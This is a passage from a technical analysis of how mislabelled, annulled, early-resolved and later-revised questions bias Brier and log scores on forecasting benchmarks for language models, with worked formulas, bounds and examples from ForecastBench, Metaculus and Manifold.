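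When the two error rates differ, the formula becomes q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f, where m is the share of true yes outcomes recorded as no and f is the share of true no outcomes recorded as yes. Menon and colleagues prove a version in which both rates can vary from question to question. The last column below uses the earlier example, in which the benchmark records a tenth of true yes outcomes as no and makes no other errors.

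| True frequency | Appears as, with 2% random flips | Appears as, with 10% of yes events missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.891 |
| 0.90 | 0.884 | 0.810 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 0.10 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.009 |

Randomly flipped labels pull the observed frequency of yes outcomes towards 0.5, which can make an underconfident forecaster look well calibrated. When events that happened are wrongly labelled "no", the observed frequency moves towards 0, so forecasters seem to overestimate how likely events are.

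Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency within groups of similar forecasts. In large samples, randomly flipping labels at rate e can raise or lower it by at most e. The log-trained model of Turtel and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.043, and their Brier-trained model had 0.057. A 2% flip rate could account for a gap of that size, but only if the two models erred differently, for example if one was overconfident where the other was underconfident.

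The distortion is harder to spot if the developer trains the model on labels with similar errors. According to *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021), a model trained with a strictly proper loss learns the frequencies in the noisy labels, given enough data. It would learn to forecast 0.970 for events that happen 99% of the time. On test questions with the same error rate, that forecast would look perfectly calibrated, while the correct forecast of 0.99 would look overconfident.

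Weather forecasters faced this problem earlier because their instruments and records also contain errors. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that proper scores reward good forecasts of the observation rather than of the truth. Under the ruling standard, 0.970 is the right forecast for a question with a 0.99 chance of meeting its criteria, since a platform that resolves 2% of questions the wrong way will resolve such questions yes 97.0% of the time. Under the criteria standard, 0.970 is a mistake, and the forecaster should say 0.99 and accept a slightly worse score.

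The Brier score adds only a tiny penalty when a forecaster reports an event's true probability instead of the probability that the benchmark will label it as having happened. For events with a 99% chance, forecasting 0.99 instead of 0.9704 adds (0.99 − 0.9704)², or about 0.0004, to the expected score. The penalty is much larger under the logarithmic score.

### The log score

The logarithmic score, written so that lower is better, is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to the recorded answer. A forecast that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 scores 0.01 if the label is right and −ln(0.01) = 4.61 if the label is flipped. In general, a flipped label adds ln[p / (1 − p)] to the log score, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the true answer. This amount has no upper limit, whereas a flipped label can add at most 1 to the Brier score on a question.

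The next table is for events that all happen, with 2% of the labels reversed.

| Forecast | Brier, correct labels | Brier, 2% flips | Log, correct labels | Log, 2% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0260 | 0.105 | 0.149 |
| 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0197 | 0.010 | 0.102 |
| 0.999 | 0.0000 | 0.0200 | 0.001 | 0.139 |

Of these forecasts, 0.999 scores best on both measures when the labels are correct, but 0.98 scores best when some labels are flipped. With flips, the two forecasts have nearly the same Brier score, but the log score is more than 40% higher (worse) for 0.999. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) includes a general form of this result. Under constant label noise, forecasters can improve their log score by clamping their probabilities, or keeping them within fixed limits, even when the true probability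 is more extreme.

A single wrong label can matter on a test of ordinary size. Turtel and colleagues report log losses of 0.5132 for the log-trained model and 0.5185 for the Brier-trained one. Suppose one label is wrong, and on that question one model gave the true answer a probability of 0.999 while the other gave it 0.9. The first model's loss on that question would be 6.9 and the second's 2.3. Averaged over 965 questions, the difference is 0.0048, nearly as large as the reported gap between the two models. Under the Brier score, the same label would make a difference of 0.0002.

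Many developers limit the damage from wrong labels by setting a floor on probabilities. Turtel and colleagues clip every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the penalty at about 6.9. They note that clipping also reduces the penalty for genuine overconfidence. A floor has a smaller theoretical drawback too. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes forecasting agents trained by reinforcement learning, shows that a log score with a floor of 0.001 is no longer strictly proper. A forecaster who thinks an outcome has a 0.0005 chance would score better on average by reporting zero, because the penalty for being wrong is the same. The average gain is only about 0.0005, so capping the penalty from flipped labels is usually worth the loss of strict propriety.

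Ghosh and colleagues argue that squared error is more robust to wrong labels than the log score because it has an upper limit. Their 2017 experiments, which examined training rather than scoring, only partly support this. They reversed labels in the training data and tested the resulting classifiers on correct labels. With 60% noise, a classifier of handwritten digits reached 97.7% accuracy when trained with squared error and 58.9% with log loss. On a set of newswire articles, log loss did better, with 46.7% accuracy to squared error's 40.8%. When scoring a fixed set of forecasts, the limit on each question's squared error holds for any dataset because it follows from the formula.

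### Bias, chance and shared errors

The flip formula gives an average. In any one benchmark, the number of wrong labels and the questions they affect vary by chance. Adding questions reduces the resulting variance in the score but not the bias. With 500 questions and independent flips at 2%, a perfect forecaster's score averages 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.006. With 5,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.002, but the average is still 0.020.

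Independent label flips add little variance to a comparison between forecasters. Suppose 500 unrelated events each have an 80% chance, and one forecaster always says 0.8 while another always says 0.7. With correct labels, the first leads by 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0036 due to chance in the event outcomes. Flipping each label with 2% probability raises the standard deviation only to 0.0037, but cuts the average lead to 0.0076.

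Confidence intervals don't reveal this bias. Turtel and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use the bootstrap, which resamples the test questions thousands of times and recalculates the scores. Each sample uses the recorded labels, errors included, so the interval accounts for random variation in which questions are sampled but not for the shift in the average. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) recommends considering a score's whole distribution, because two ways of correcting for observation error can produce scores with the same average but different variability.

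Bias does the most harm when the scores being compared rely on labels with different error rates. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) warns that even a proper score may rank forecasts wrongly if their test data contain different amounts of noise. A live benchmark that scores each new model on new questions runs this risk. If a calibrated system's true Brier score improves from 0.12 to 0.11 over a year while the share of reversed labels rises from 1% to 4%, its observed score worsens from 0.125 to 0.132. Ferro describes the same danger in weather records, where changes in the quality of observations can mask real changes in forecasting skill.

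Chance affects scores more when related questions share errors than when errors are independent. Suppose the 500 questions form 25 groups of 20, each group relies on one data feed or one reading of a common rule, and each group has a 2% chance of being entirely wrong. The average error rate is still 2%, but there is a 60% chance that every label is right, and otherwise at least 4% are wrong. The standard deviation of a perfect forecaster's score is 0.028, compared with 0.006 for independent errors. The errors in a group may also all be in the same direction, such as yes events recorded as no, and then they won't cancel out.

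The same mistake can also appear in several benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and in MMLU-Pro's answer key had passed unchanged into later benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many variants. Forecasting benchmarks that copy rulings from the same platform can also share errors, so a model that does well on two of them may have benefited twice from one bad ruling.

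Agreement between test sets is therefore weaker evidence of sound rankings than it seems. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and estimated that 37% of its development set had errors. The top 30 systems on that set ranked similarly on the hidden test set, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.664. Systems separated by small gaps also kept their order more often than chance. The rankings may be sound despite the errors, but *SALUS* suggests that the two sets may share the same kinds of error and reward the same systems for matching them. Nobody outside the benchmark can check this, because the test labels are secret.

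Benchmark developers can use simulation to test how random label errors affect their rankings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which compares the safety of language models across countries, reversed labels at random 1,000 times, using error rates based on observed disagreements as well as some higher rates. The rankings changed little, with average rank correlations (Spearman's ρ) of 0.933 to 0.975. The same test would be easy to run on a forecasting benchmark, since it needs only the stored forecasts and labels. However, the paper acknowledges that the test doesn't rule out systematic bias.

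The most damaging errors are those that a resolver shares with a forecaster. If an AI system misreads a type of source when it forecasts, and a similar system makes the same mistake when it assigns the label, the forecaster gets credit for being wrong. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong for this reason, and on those questions one system gave a probability of 0.9 to the wrong answer while its rival gave 0.9 to the right one. The first system's score improves by 0.016 and the rival's worsens by 0.016. Two systems that would score the same with correct labels now appear 0.032 apart, more than three times the largest average gap that flipping 2% of labels at random could create.

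Turtel and colleagues hide the forecasts from their resolver so it can't copy an answer, but two systems can still independently misread the same news report. In Bosse and colleagues' dataset, agents running on Gemini 3 Pro assigned most of the labels, and Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster. Their resolvers made related judgements. Two copies with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a third, differently prompted copy on 100 or more. All three tended to accept search snippets at face value.

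There is no sign that shared errors decided the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro made its forecasts from research gathered by GPT-5, so the forecaster and the resolver didn't start from the same search results. Assuming the two models' forecasts differed by 0.3 on each mislabelled question, 2.5% of all labels would have to be reversed, all in Gemini's favour, for shared errors to explain its lead of 0.015.

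## Annulled, unresolved and early-resolved questions

Most benchmark builders drop any question that didn't end in yes or no, so a forecast on such a question is usually left out of the score rather than scored against a wrong label. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), which examines how language models' forecasting errors relate to what the models remember, drops closed Polymarket markets on this basis. Dropping questions does no harm if the missing ones resemble the rest, but often they don't, because whether a question gets an answer can depend on the event, the wording or the source.

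### How often questions end without an answer

Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. By its own counts, Metaculus annulled 15 of 424 questions (3.5%) in its tournament for AI forecasters in the first quarter of 2025, and 30 of 327 (9.2%) in the spring 2026 tournament.

The best figures for Manifold come from Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026). *Crowds Believe in You* compares markets in which people ask about their own future, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday, with markets about outside events. Among the outside-event markets, 4.6% were cancelled, 1.8% resolved to a probability and 2.8% were still unresolved.

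| Questions | Number | Share without a usable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, historical rate from Bosse and colleagues | not given | about 8% |
| Metaculus AI tournament, early 2025 | 424 | 3.5% |
| Metaculus AI tournament, spring 2026 | 327 | 9.2% |
| Manifold, outside events | 87,457 | 9.2% |
| Manifold, creators' own futures | 6,475 | 8.0% |
| Bosse and colleagues' hand-checked sample | 100 | 3% |

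These rates depend on which questions people count. Chen and colleagues counted only markets due to close before July 2026, almost four months before they collected the data. Only 70% of all 139,818 yes-or-no markets in Manifold's play money had resolved yes or no, but that total includes markets that were still open. A count over Metaculus's whole history has to combine "Ambiguous" and "Annulled" questions, because the site used "Ambiguous" for every unanswerable question until it introduced "Annulled" in April 2023. The count should also leave out conditional pairs, such as "if it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" and "if it doesn't rain today, will it rain tomorrow?", because one condition always turns out to be false and the site automatically annuls that half of the pair.

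The annulment rate can also vary within a tournament. Only one of the 100 spring 2026 questions that professional forecasters answered was annulled, compared with 29 of the other 227. Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random, apart from some scheduling constraints. A purely random draw would include so few annulled questions less than once in a thousand tries, so the two groups probably differed for some other reason, such as extra checking of the questions that professionals would see.

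Bosse and colleagues estimate their annulment rate at 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and present it as better than Metaculus's. It may well be, but the interval is wide. A low rate can also mean that a resolver annuls too few questions. Their AI resolvers annulled 0.3% of the full set and missed two of the three annulments that the human checker called for.

### Why dropping questions can bias a score

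An event can prevent the release of the data needed to resolve a question, as the US government shutdown did for one of Bosse and colleagues' questions. Suppose a benchmark includes a monthly question on whether unemployment will rise, and shutdowns tend to raise it. The months without data would then be mostly months when unemployment rose, so the remaining labels would understate how often it rises.

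Metaculus warns against wording a question so that it has no clear way to resolve no, which leaves yes and annulment as the only realistic results. A question about whether a minister secretly knew of a payment might have this problem, because a leaked email could prove that the minister knew, but nothing is likely to prove that the minister didn't. A platform could resolve such a question as no if no evidence appears, but some of those resolutions would be wrong.

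When a question's resolution source disappears, Metaculus normally looks for an equivalent source unless the question rules that out, while another platform might annul the question. The same event could then be included in one benchmark and missing from another.

The size of the distortion follows from a short formula. Let q be the probability of the event, s₁ the chance that the question gets an answer if the event happens, and s₀ the chance that it gets one if the event doesn't happen. Among the questions that keep their answers, the share of yes labels is

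q s₁ / [q s₁ + (1 − q) s₀].

For an uncertain event, this equals q only if s₁ = s₀. Suppose q is 0.5, every yes outcome gets an answer, and a fifth of the no outcomes do not. The share of yes labels is then 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and a forecaster who says 0.56 will score better on average than one who says 0.5. The Brier score still rewards honest reporting, but of the chance of yes given that the question gets an answer, rather than the overall chance of yes. In the minister's case s₀ is 0, so the best forecast is 1 even if the minister probably knew nothing.

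Dropping questions can change a score even when yes and no outcomes are dropped equally often. Borderline cases are more likely to be annulled than clear ones, and forecasters are often unsure about them, so the remaining questions may be easier. This is a reason not to compare raw Brier scores between a benchmark that often annuls questions and one that rarely does.

Some builders deliberately select on the outcome. Wang and colleagues point out that Hindcast, another benchmark from 2026, keeps a Polymarket market only if Reddit posts from before the close strongly supported the side that later won. That removes upsets, so a system that just followed Reddit opinion would do very well. A builder who removes unclear questions before anyone knows the outcome can't be influenced by the answer.

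### Worst-case bounds

A builder who can't tell why answers are missing can still calculate how much they could matter. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 80 end in annulment, and a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.150 on the other 920. The squared errors on those 920 add up to 138. Each annulled question would have added between 0 and 1, so the score on the full set must lie between

138 / 1,000 = 0.138 and (138 + 80) / 1,000 = 0.218.

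The width of this range is 0.08, the share of questions without an answer.

Only a forecaster who gave 0 or 1 on every annulled question could reach both ends of the range. If the benchmark stored the forecasts, the builder can narrow the range, because the squared error of a forecast p can only be (1 − p)² or p². The next table assumes the same forecast on all 80 questions.

| Forecast on the annulled questions | Lowest full-set score | Highest full-set score |
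| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 0.8 | 0.141 | 0.189 |
| 1.0 | 0.138 | 0.218 |

A forecaster who said 0.5 gets the same score whatever the missing answers were. The bounds are much wider for the log score. Even if probabilities are floored at 0.001, the 80 missing answers could raise the average over 1,000 questions by up to 0.55.

Chen and colleagues used bounds of this kind to check a calibration result. For each group of markets, they subtracted the average final price from the share that resolved yes, so a negative gap means that prices were too high. They then added the markets that had no yes-or-no answer and recalculated the gap in three ways, treating each added market's outcome as equal to its price, then all of them as no, then all of them as yes.

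| Gap, in percentage points | Answered markets only | Missing ones as priced | All missing ones no | All missing ones yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creators' own futures | −4.5 | −4.1 | −7.9 | +0.1 |
| Outside events | −1.0 | −0.9 | −4.7 | +4.6 |

Traders still appear too optimistic about other people's goals in the first two checks, but the gap vanishes if every missing market would have resolved yes. For outside events, even the sign of the gap is uncertain. The all-no and all-yes results differ by about 8 points in the first row and 9 in the second. These differences again match the share of missing markets, as they must, because changing one market from no to yes changes its gap by exactly 1, whatever the price.

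The main claim is about the difference between the two groups, and it holds if the missing markets in both groups are all counted as no or all counted as yes. It would reverse only if the missing markets resolved very differently in the two groups, for example if nearly all those about people's own futures were yes and nearly all those about outside events were no. There is little reason to expect that, because the groups lost a similar share of their markets.

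### Bounds on the lead between two forecasters

Separate bounds for each forecaster make a ranking look less certain than it is. If a second forecaster in the earlier benchmark with 80 annulled questions scored 0.160 on the other 920, its widest possible range would be 0.147 to 0.227, compared with 0.138 to 0.218 for the first. The ranges overlap almost completely, which suggests that either forecaster could be better on the full set.

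But comparing the ranges allows the same missing answer to be yes for one forecaster and no for the other. Each question has only one answer, so the builder should calculate the bounds on the difference between their scores directly. For example, if the first forecaster gave 0.8 to every annulled question and the second gave 0.75, the builder should score both forecasts for each question against the same answer before taking the difference.

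| | Answered questions | Annulled questions | First forecaster's lead on all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 80 would have been yes | 9.2 ahead | 1.8 ahead | 0.011 |
| All 80 would have been no | 9.2 ahead | 6.2 behind | 0.003 |

The middle columns give total squared error. The first forecaster leads whether the missing answers are all yes or all no, and any mixture gives a result between those two, so the missing answers can't change the ranking.

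As with a flipped label, switching one missing answer from no to yes changes the gap between two squared errors by twice the difference between the forecasts. The range for the lead therefore has a width of

2 × (share missing) × (mean absolute difference between the two forecasts on the missing questions).

Here that is 2 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.008. The range would be zero if the two forecasters gave the same probabilities on the annulled questions, and 0.16 if they were certain of opposite answers. Large language models often give similar forecasts, so a benchmark may be able to rank two of them with confidence even if neither score is known precisely.

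### Questions that resolve early

Early resolution can also reveal a question's answer. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues tested their system on questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One of them asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The question could not have resolved to no before 2036, so a forecaster who knows that it resolved by January 2024 knows that the answer is yes.

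In the selection formula, s₀ is 0 in this case. A question's inclusion can also reveal that the answer was no. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a 2025 test could include the question only if the answer was no.

The paper estimates that at least 3.8% of the questions in the Halawi dataset resolved early in this way, as did at least 10% of those in a dataset that Tao and colleagues published in 2025, with outcomes up to August 2024. If one system works out the answers to those questions and another gives them all 0.5, the first gains 0.25 on each. This improves its average score by about 0.010 on the Halawi set and 0.025 on the Tao set, as much as many of the gaps between leading models. The paper acknowledges that it has no proof that any published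 score benefited. A model can benefit only if it treats the questions as a backtest, and many prompts present the earlier date as the current one.

A builder can remove part of the clue by hiding each question's resolution date. But a system with access to today's date can still infer that a question with a deadline far in the future must have resolved early, because the test only includes questions that have answers.

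Newer benchmarks can have the same flaw. Wang and colleagues posed the questions in FABench as of 1 July 2026, with deadlines up to 184 days later, but settled all the outcomes by 17 September. The median deadline was 62 days, so most had passed by then, but the remaining questions could be included only if they resolved early. One of the paper's sample questions asks whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 30 September. FABench includes a Polymarket question only if it resolved by 16 September, so a market with that deadline could qualify only if the answer was yes. An earlier set from the same team, posed in March 2026, includes a question with a deadline 671 days later, at the start of 2028.

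Early resolution also distorts the scores of forecasters who never exploit it. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events with random timing and a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each would happen by its deadline. Events seemed to happen more often than this forecaster had predicted whenever Lehmann collected the outcomes before the last deadline had passed, but not after it.

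Lehmann also found this effect in real data, using 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions taken from Metaculus in August 2024. Only 35 (1.7%) had a scheduled resolution date after that month, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the measured frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points at any given forecast probability. This would make a calibrated forecaster look too cautious, and one who exaggerated the chance of events look better than they were. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

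Live benchmarks avoid giving away answers, but their early results can have the same bias. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different event will happen by 31 December. Each event has a 30% chance of happening, and the events that do happen are spread evenly over the year.

| Forecast on every question | Score on 30 June, with 15 yes answers | Score after 31 December, with 30 yes and 70 no |
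| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

In June, the forecaster who gives a probability of 0.6 has a large lead because none of the questions has had time to resolve "no". Scores on a leaderboard should therefore be calculated after the deadlines, or should at least exclude questions that resolve early until the rest of their group is due.

Metaculus scores forecasts for as long as a question is open. When an event happens early, it closes the question and counts the points earned up to that moment. Forecasters sometimes ask it to move the closing time back to before the event, but it refuses if the timing affects the answer. Backdating would erase the last forecasts before an event, while forecasts from similar periods without an event would still count. Forecasters would then get the best scores by understating the chance of events that seemed close.

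### Keeping only questions that could have gone either way

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends keeping a question in a backtest only if the builder could have verified every possible answer by the evaluation date. For a question with a deadline, the builder should therefore check the deadline rather than the date of the ruling. Under this rule, the Sudan question can't enter a backtest until 2036, even though its answer has been known for years. Lehmann proposes the same filter.

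In Lehmann's data the filter removes only 35 questions, because Metaculus had been collecting questions for years and most of the deadlines had passed. The filter restricts a backtest of a new model more, because the backtest can use only questions that resolved after the model's training data ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that developers now release models sooner after that date, which leaves a shorter period for these questions. If the period is four months, the filter excludes every question with a deadline after those four months. The remaining questions test short-range forecasting, and skill at that may not carry over to longer horizons.

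Many benchmark builders shrink the set further by requiring a minimum number of human forecasters, which they take as a sign that a question is worth asking. In each month of the second half of 2024, more than half of the questions that resolved on Manifold had fewer than 12 forecasters, and some of those questions were reasonable.

Writing new questions about past events can replace the lost ones, but it introduces a similar bias because news reports mostly cover things that happened. A company that closes in early 2025 gets little coverage afterwards, so a program that generates questions from the news is unlikely to produce one about its revenue that autumn, even though a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have asked about it. The same paper tested how much this selection reveals about the answers by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer questions without any background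 articles. DeBERTa was right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions from the news-based Daily Oracle, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it was right 55% and 59% of the time.

As a better long-term solution, Lehmann suggests asking for probabilities over time. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. Nobody can fully score those forecasts until 2038. If the survey had given a probability for each year, researchers could already score the years that have passed. Benchmark designers could likewise ask for the chance of a civil war by the end of each year from 2026 to 2035, and score each forecast when its date arrives. This doesn't help with old questions, for which people gave only a single number.

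### Four ways to treat a missing answer

Dropping questions without a resolution is the simplest approach and requires no assumption about what would have happened. It is reasonable when few resolutions are missing and the forecasters being compared gave similar probabilities. Readers can judge the possible bias only if the benchmark's builder reports how many questions were dropped.

Another option is to use the last market price, m, in place of the label. ForecastBench does something similar for market questions that are still open. This avoids the early lead for forecasters who favour yes, because questions about events that haven't happened yet stay in the score. The drawback is that the squared error against a price, (p − m)², isn't comparable with an ordinary Brier score. If m is the true probability, the expected squared error against the eventual answer is

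m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p² = (p − m)² + m(1 − m).

Scoring against the price m leaves out the last term, m(1 − m). A system that copies a price of 0.4 therefore gets a perfect 0 instead of its expected score of 0.24. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* raises the same problem with ForecastBench, where a system that finds the current crowd forecast can match the benchmark's standard without doing any forecasting. Adding m(1 − m) back puts the questions on the usual scale, but every forecaster gets the same addition, so the gaps between them don't change and copying the price remains a winning strategy.

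Scoring a forecast against the last market price makes more sense for an open question, which may still get an answer, than for a cancelled one. Manifold returns traders' stakes when it cancels a market, so traders consider only the cases where the question gets an answer. The market price is therefore an estimate of the chance of a yes if the question is answered, which can differ from the chance that the event happens.

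A benchmark builder can instead report the missing questions separately, stating how many there are, why they are missing and the bounds on each lead. Metaculus did part of this for spring 2026 when it published both the 327 questions it asked and the 297 it scored. Calculating the bounds requires only the stored forecasts and a few lines of code.

The last option is to ask forecasters for the chance of annulment as well. Someone might give 0.50 to yes, 0.42 to no and 0.08 to annulment, and the benchmark would add up the squared errors on all three. Every question would then get a score once the platform resolves or annuls it, so there would be no selection effect to correct. But part of the score would measure how well a system predicts when the platform will annul questions, and existing human forecasts and market prices don't include a probability of annulment. The three probabilities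 also wouldn't give the chance of the event itself, since 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.42) = 0.54 is the chance of yes given that the question isn't annulled.

The table applies these methods to the benchmark with 80 annulled questions, assuming a forecast of 0.8 and a last price of 0.7 for each of those questions.

| Treatment | Reported Brier score | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the questions | 0.150 | Biased if answers go missing selectively |
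| Score against the last price | 0.139 | Lower than a real score, and rewards copying |
| Same, with m(1 − m) added | 0.156 | Assumes the price was right |
| Report separately | 0.150, with a range of 0.141 to 0.189 | Gives no single figure for the full set |
| Ask for a chance of annulment | Needs a three-way score | Rewards knowledge of the platform |

Reporting annulled questions separately is usually best, because it keeps the ordinary score and shows how much the missing answers could change it. A benchmark builder who can wait for the deadline doesn't need any of these methods for questions that are still open.

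## Answers that depend on the source or are revised later

Even a question that resolves cleanly can have two defensible answers if two sources publish different figures or one source revises its figure. ForecastBench resolves market questions by copying the platform's ruling, which rarely changes once it is final. The rest are dataset questions, for which its program rechecks the data every night and uses the latest version.

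### ForecastBench's dataset questions

Karger and colleagues ask for up to eight forecasts on each dataset question, each for a different future date. The label for each date usually depends on two values from the source, so it can change if the source later revises either one.

The table shows one question from each source. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the ACLED, FRED and Wikipedia questions as examples from the round of 28 September 2025.

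| Source | The answer is yes if | What could change the answer later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACLED | The Philippines has more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than its 30-day average over the 360 days before the round | Late reports, new sources |
| FRED | The Cleveland Fed's 30-year expected inflation rate is higher on 28 September 2026 than a year earlier | Revised estimates |
| DBnomics | Abbeville is warmer on the later of two days | Corrected readings |
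| Wikipedia | The swimmer Summer McIntosh still holds the 400 m individual medley record on 28 October 2025 | Edits to the page |
| Yahoo! Finance | Ross Stores' shares close higher on the later of two dates | Adjustments for share splits |

The written criteria don't specify which version of the data counts. The Abbeville question resolves to the value on the DBnomics page "once the data is published", which fits the first published value at least as well as the latest one. If Météo-France corrected a reading a year later and the label changed, a forecaster could reasonably argue that the original label was right.

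The same ACLED data can also reach ForecastBench through market questions, which come from four platforms, including the RAND Forecasting Initiative's. RAND's *how many protests and riots will ACLED record in Colombia?* (2023) covered June 2023 to May 2024 and took its answer from ACLED's live dashboard. The count was 2,404, in the 2,250 to 2,999 band. If ACLED revised such a count, ForecastBench would keep the label it had copied from RAND but could change the label of a dataset question about the same protests. ACLED would have to remove at least 155 events or add at least 596 to move the Colombian total into another band.

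### Market questions that are still open

Karger and colleagues originally scored an open market question against the previous day's crowd forecast, which they expected to move towards the truth as the resolution date approached. This removes luck from the score. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and two forecasts give it 0.8 and 0.7. With a yes-or-no label, the first forecast scores better by 0.05 if the event happens and worse by 0.15 if it doesn't, so it is better by 0.01 on average. The first always scores better by 0.01 when both are scored against a crowd forecast of 0.8.

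But if the crowd wrongly estimates 0.7, the second forecaster leads by 0.01 instead. Adding questions won't help if the crowd makes the same mistake on all of them, and the error in the ranking goes away only as the questions resolve.

ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, which lets systems use any tools, seems to have dropped this interim scoring. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the market score of ForecastBench's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records who made their predictions in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. Using only those 57, Dominus got a Brier Index of 75.58, and the published figure was 75.6. The two would be unlikely to agree so closely if the leaderboard still scored the other 33 questions against crowd forecasts.

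The leaderboard gives market and dataset questions equal total weight. For the superforecasters, 57 market questions count as much as 521 dataset questions, so one wrong market label distorts their overall score about nine times as much as one wrong dataset label.

### What a changed label does to the leaderboard

The rule for dataset questions probably still applies. Bastani and colleagues mention no change to it in their account of the 2025 redesign. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the leaderboard, describes a system that still collects resolutions every night. Dominus reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also announced new dataset questions for autumn 2026.

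The redesign did change how much a revised label matters, because ForecastBench now adjusts each score for the question's difficulty. For a dataset question, it estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, which splits each squared error into a part for the forecaster, a part for the question and a remainder. If everyone does badly on a question, its estimated difficulty is high. The next table shows roughly how this works when three equally skilled forecasters answer a question whose label later changes from yes to no.

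| Forecast | Squared error, label yes | Compared with average | Squared error, label no | Compared with average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.037 | 0.81 | +0.163 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.007 | 0.64 | −0.007 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | +0.043 | 0.49 | −0.157 |

All three raw errors rise steeply. The middle forecaster's adjusted score stays the same because the question now looks harder, and the adjustment removes the part of the change that all three forecasters share. The adjustment doesn't preserve their ranking, though, and the forecaster who scored best now scores worst.

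In 2025, the public code repository of Karger and colleagues had three issues tagged "resolution" and six tagged "data". The team was tracking such problems, but the tags don't show whether any label changed as a result. The team publishes the history of its resolution files, so comparing old and new versions is a better way to find out. If a label changed from yes to no between versions with no change in the code, that would suggest a revision at the source.

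### Revised economic figures

Revisions to official figures can be large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, published three successive estimates of the number of jobs that US employers added in June 2025.

| Date of report | Jobs added in June 2025 | More than 100,000? | More than zero? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 July 2025 | 147,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 August 2025 | 14,000 | No | Yes |
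| 5 September 2025 | −13,000 | No | No |

A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.8 to "more than 100,000" would have a squared error of 0.04 in July and 0.64 from August. The answer to "more than zero" depends on whether the rule counts the first revision or the second. The bureau also revises its employment figures every year against tax records, so even September's number was not final.

Economists call each dated version of a data series a vintage. A question that compares two dates needs both values from the same vintage. Suppose a price index stands at 120 when forecasts are due. The agency then changes the base year, which divides every value by 1.1, and the next figure is 110. That equals 121 on the old scale, so prices rose, but a program that compared 110 with a stored value of 120 would record a fall.

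Reading both values from the latest download avoids this mistake, but the starting value may then differ from the one forecasters saw. Bastani and colleagues give forecasters the current value of each series, usually from about ten days before the deadline. If that value is 2.0 and a forecaster correctly expects 2.1, the label should be yes. If the source later revises the starting value to 2.2, the label becomes no, and the forecaster loses points for relying on the number in the question.

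### Conflict counts

Death tolls and event counts keep changing for longer than most economic figures because reports from war zones arrive late. They can also fall. Israeli officials first said that about 1,400 people had been killed in the attack of 7 October 2023, but that November the foreign ministry lowered the figure to about 1,200. The answer to a question about whether the attack killed more than 1,300 people would have changed from yes to no.

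ACLED revises its whole database as it finds new sources. On 17 June 2025, it added 13,802 events and at least 24,000 deaths to its record of the war in Ukraine since February 2022. Spread evenly, that is about 600 extra deaths a month, which would change the answer to a question about whether monthly deaths passed a threshold if the original count fell short by less than 600. Most updates add events, but ACLED's *Data update* also lists a correction that reduced the number of armed clashes in Brazil.

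When ACLED adds a new source for past years as well as the present, event counts tend to rise on both sides of a comparison. ACLED's *Update Log* records two new sources for the Philippines in March 2025, with coverage from 2018. That change should have little effect on the riots question in the first table, because the new sources cover both the 30-day and 360-day periods it compares. Other changes affect only one side of a comparison.

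| Country | Change in ACLED's data | Recent counts compared with earlier ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | About 95 events a month arrive one to three months late | Too low at first |
| Nigeria | A source of about 20% of events stopped in March 2025; ACLED filled the gap for March to September in March 2026 | Too low for up to a year |
| Somalia | New local reporters raised weekly events by about 50% from June 2025, with no additions for earlier months | Too high |
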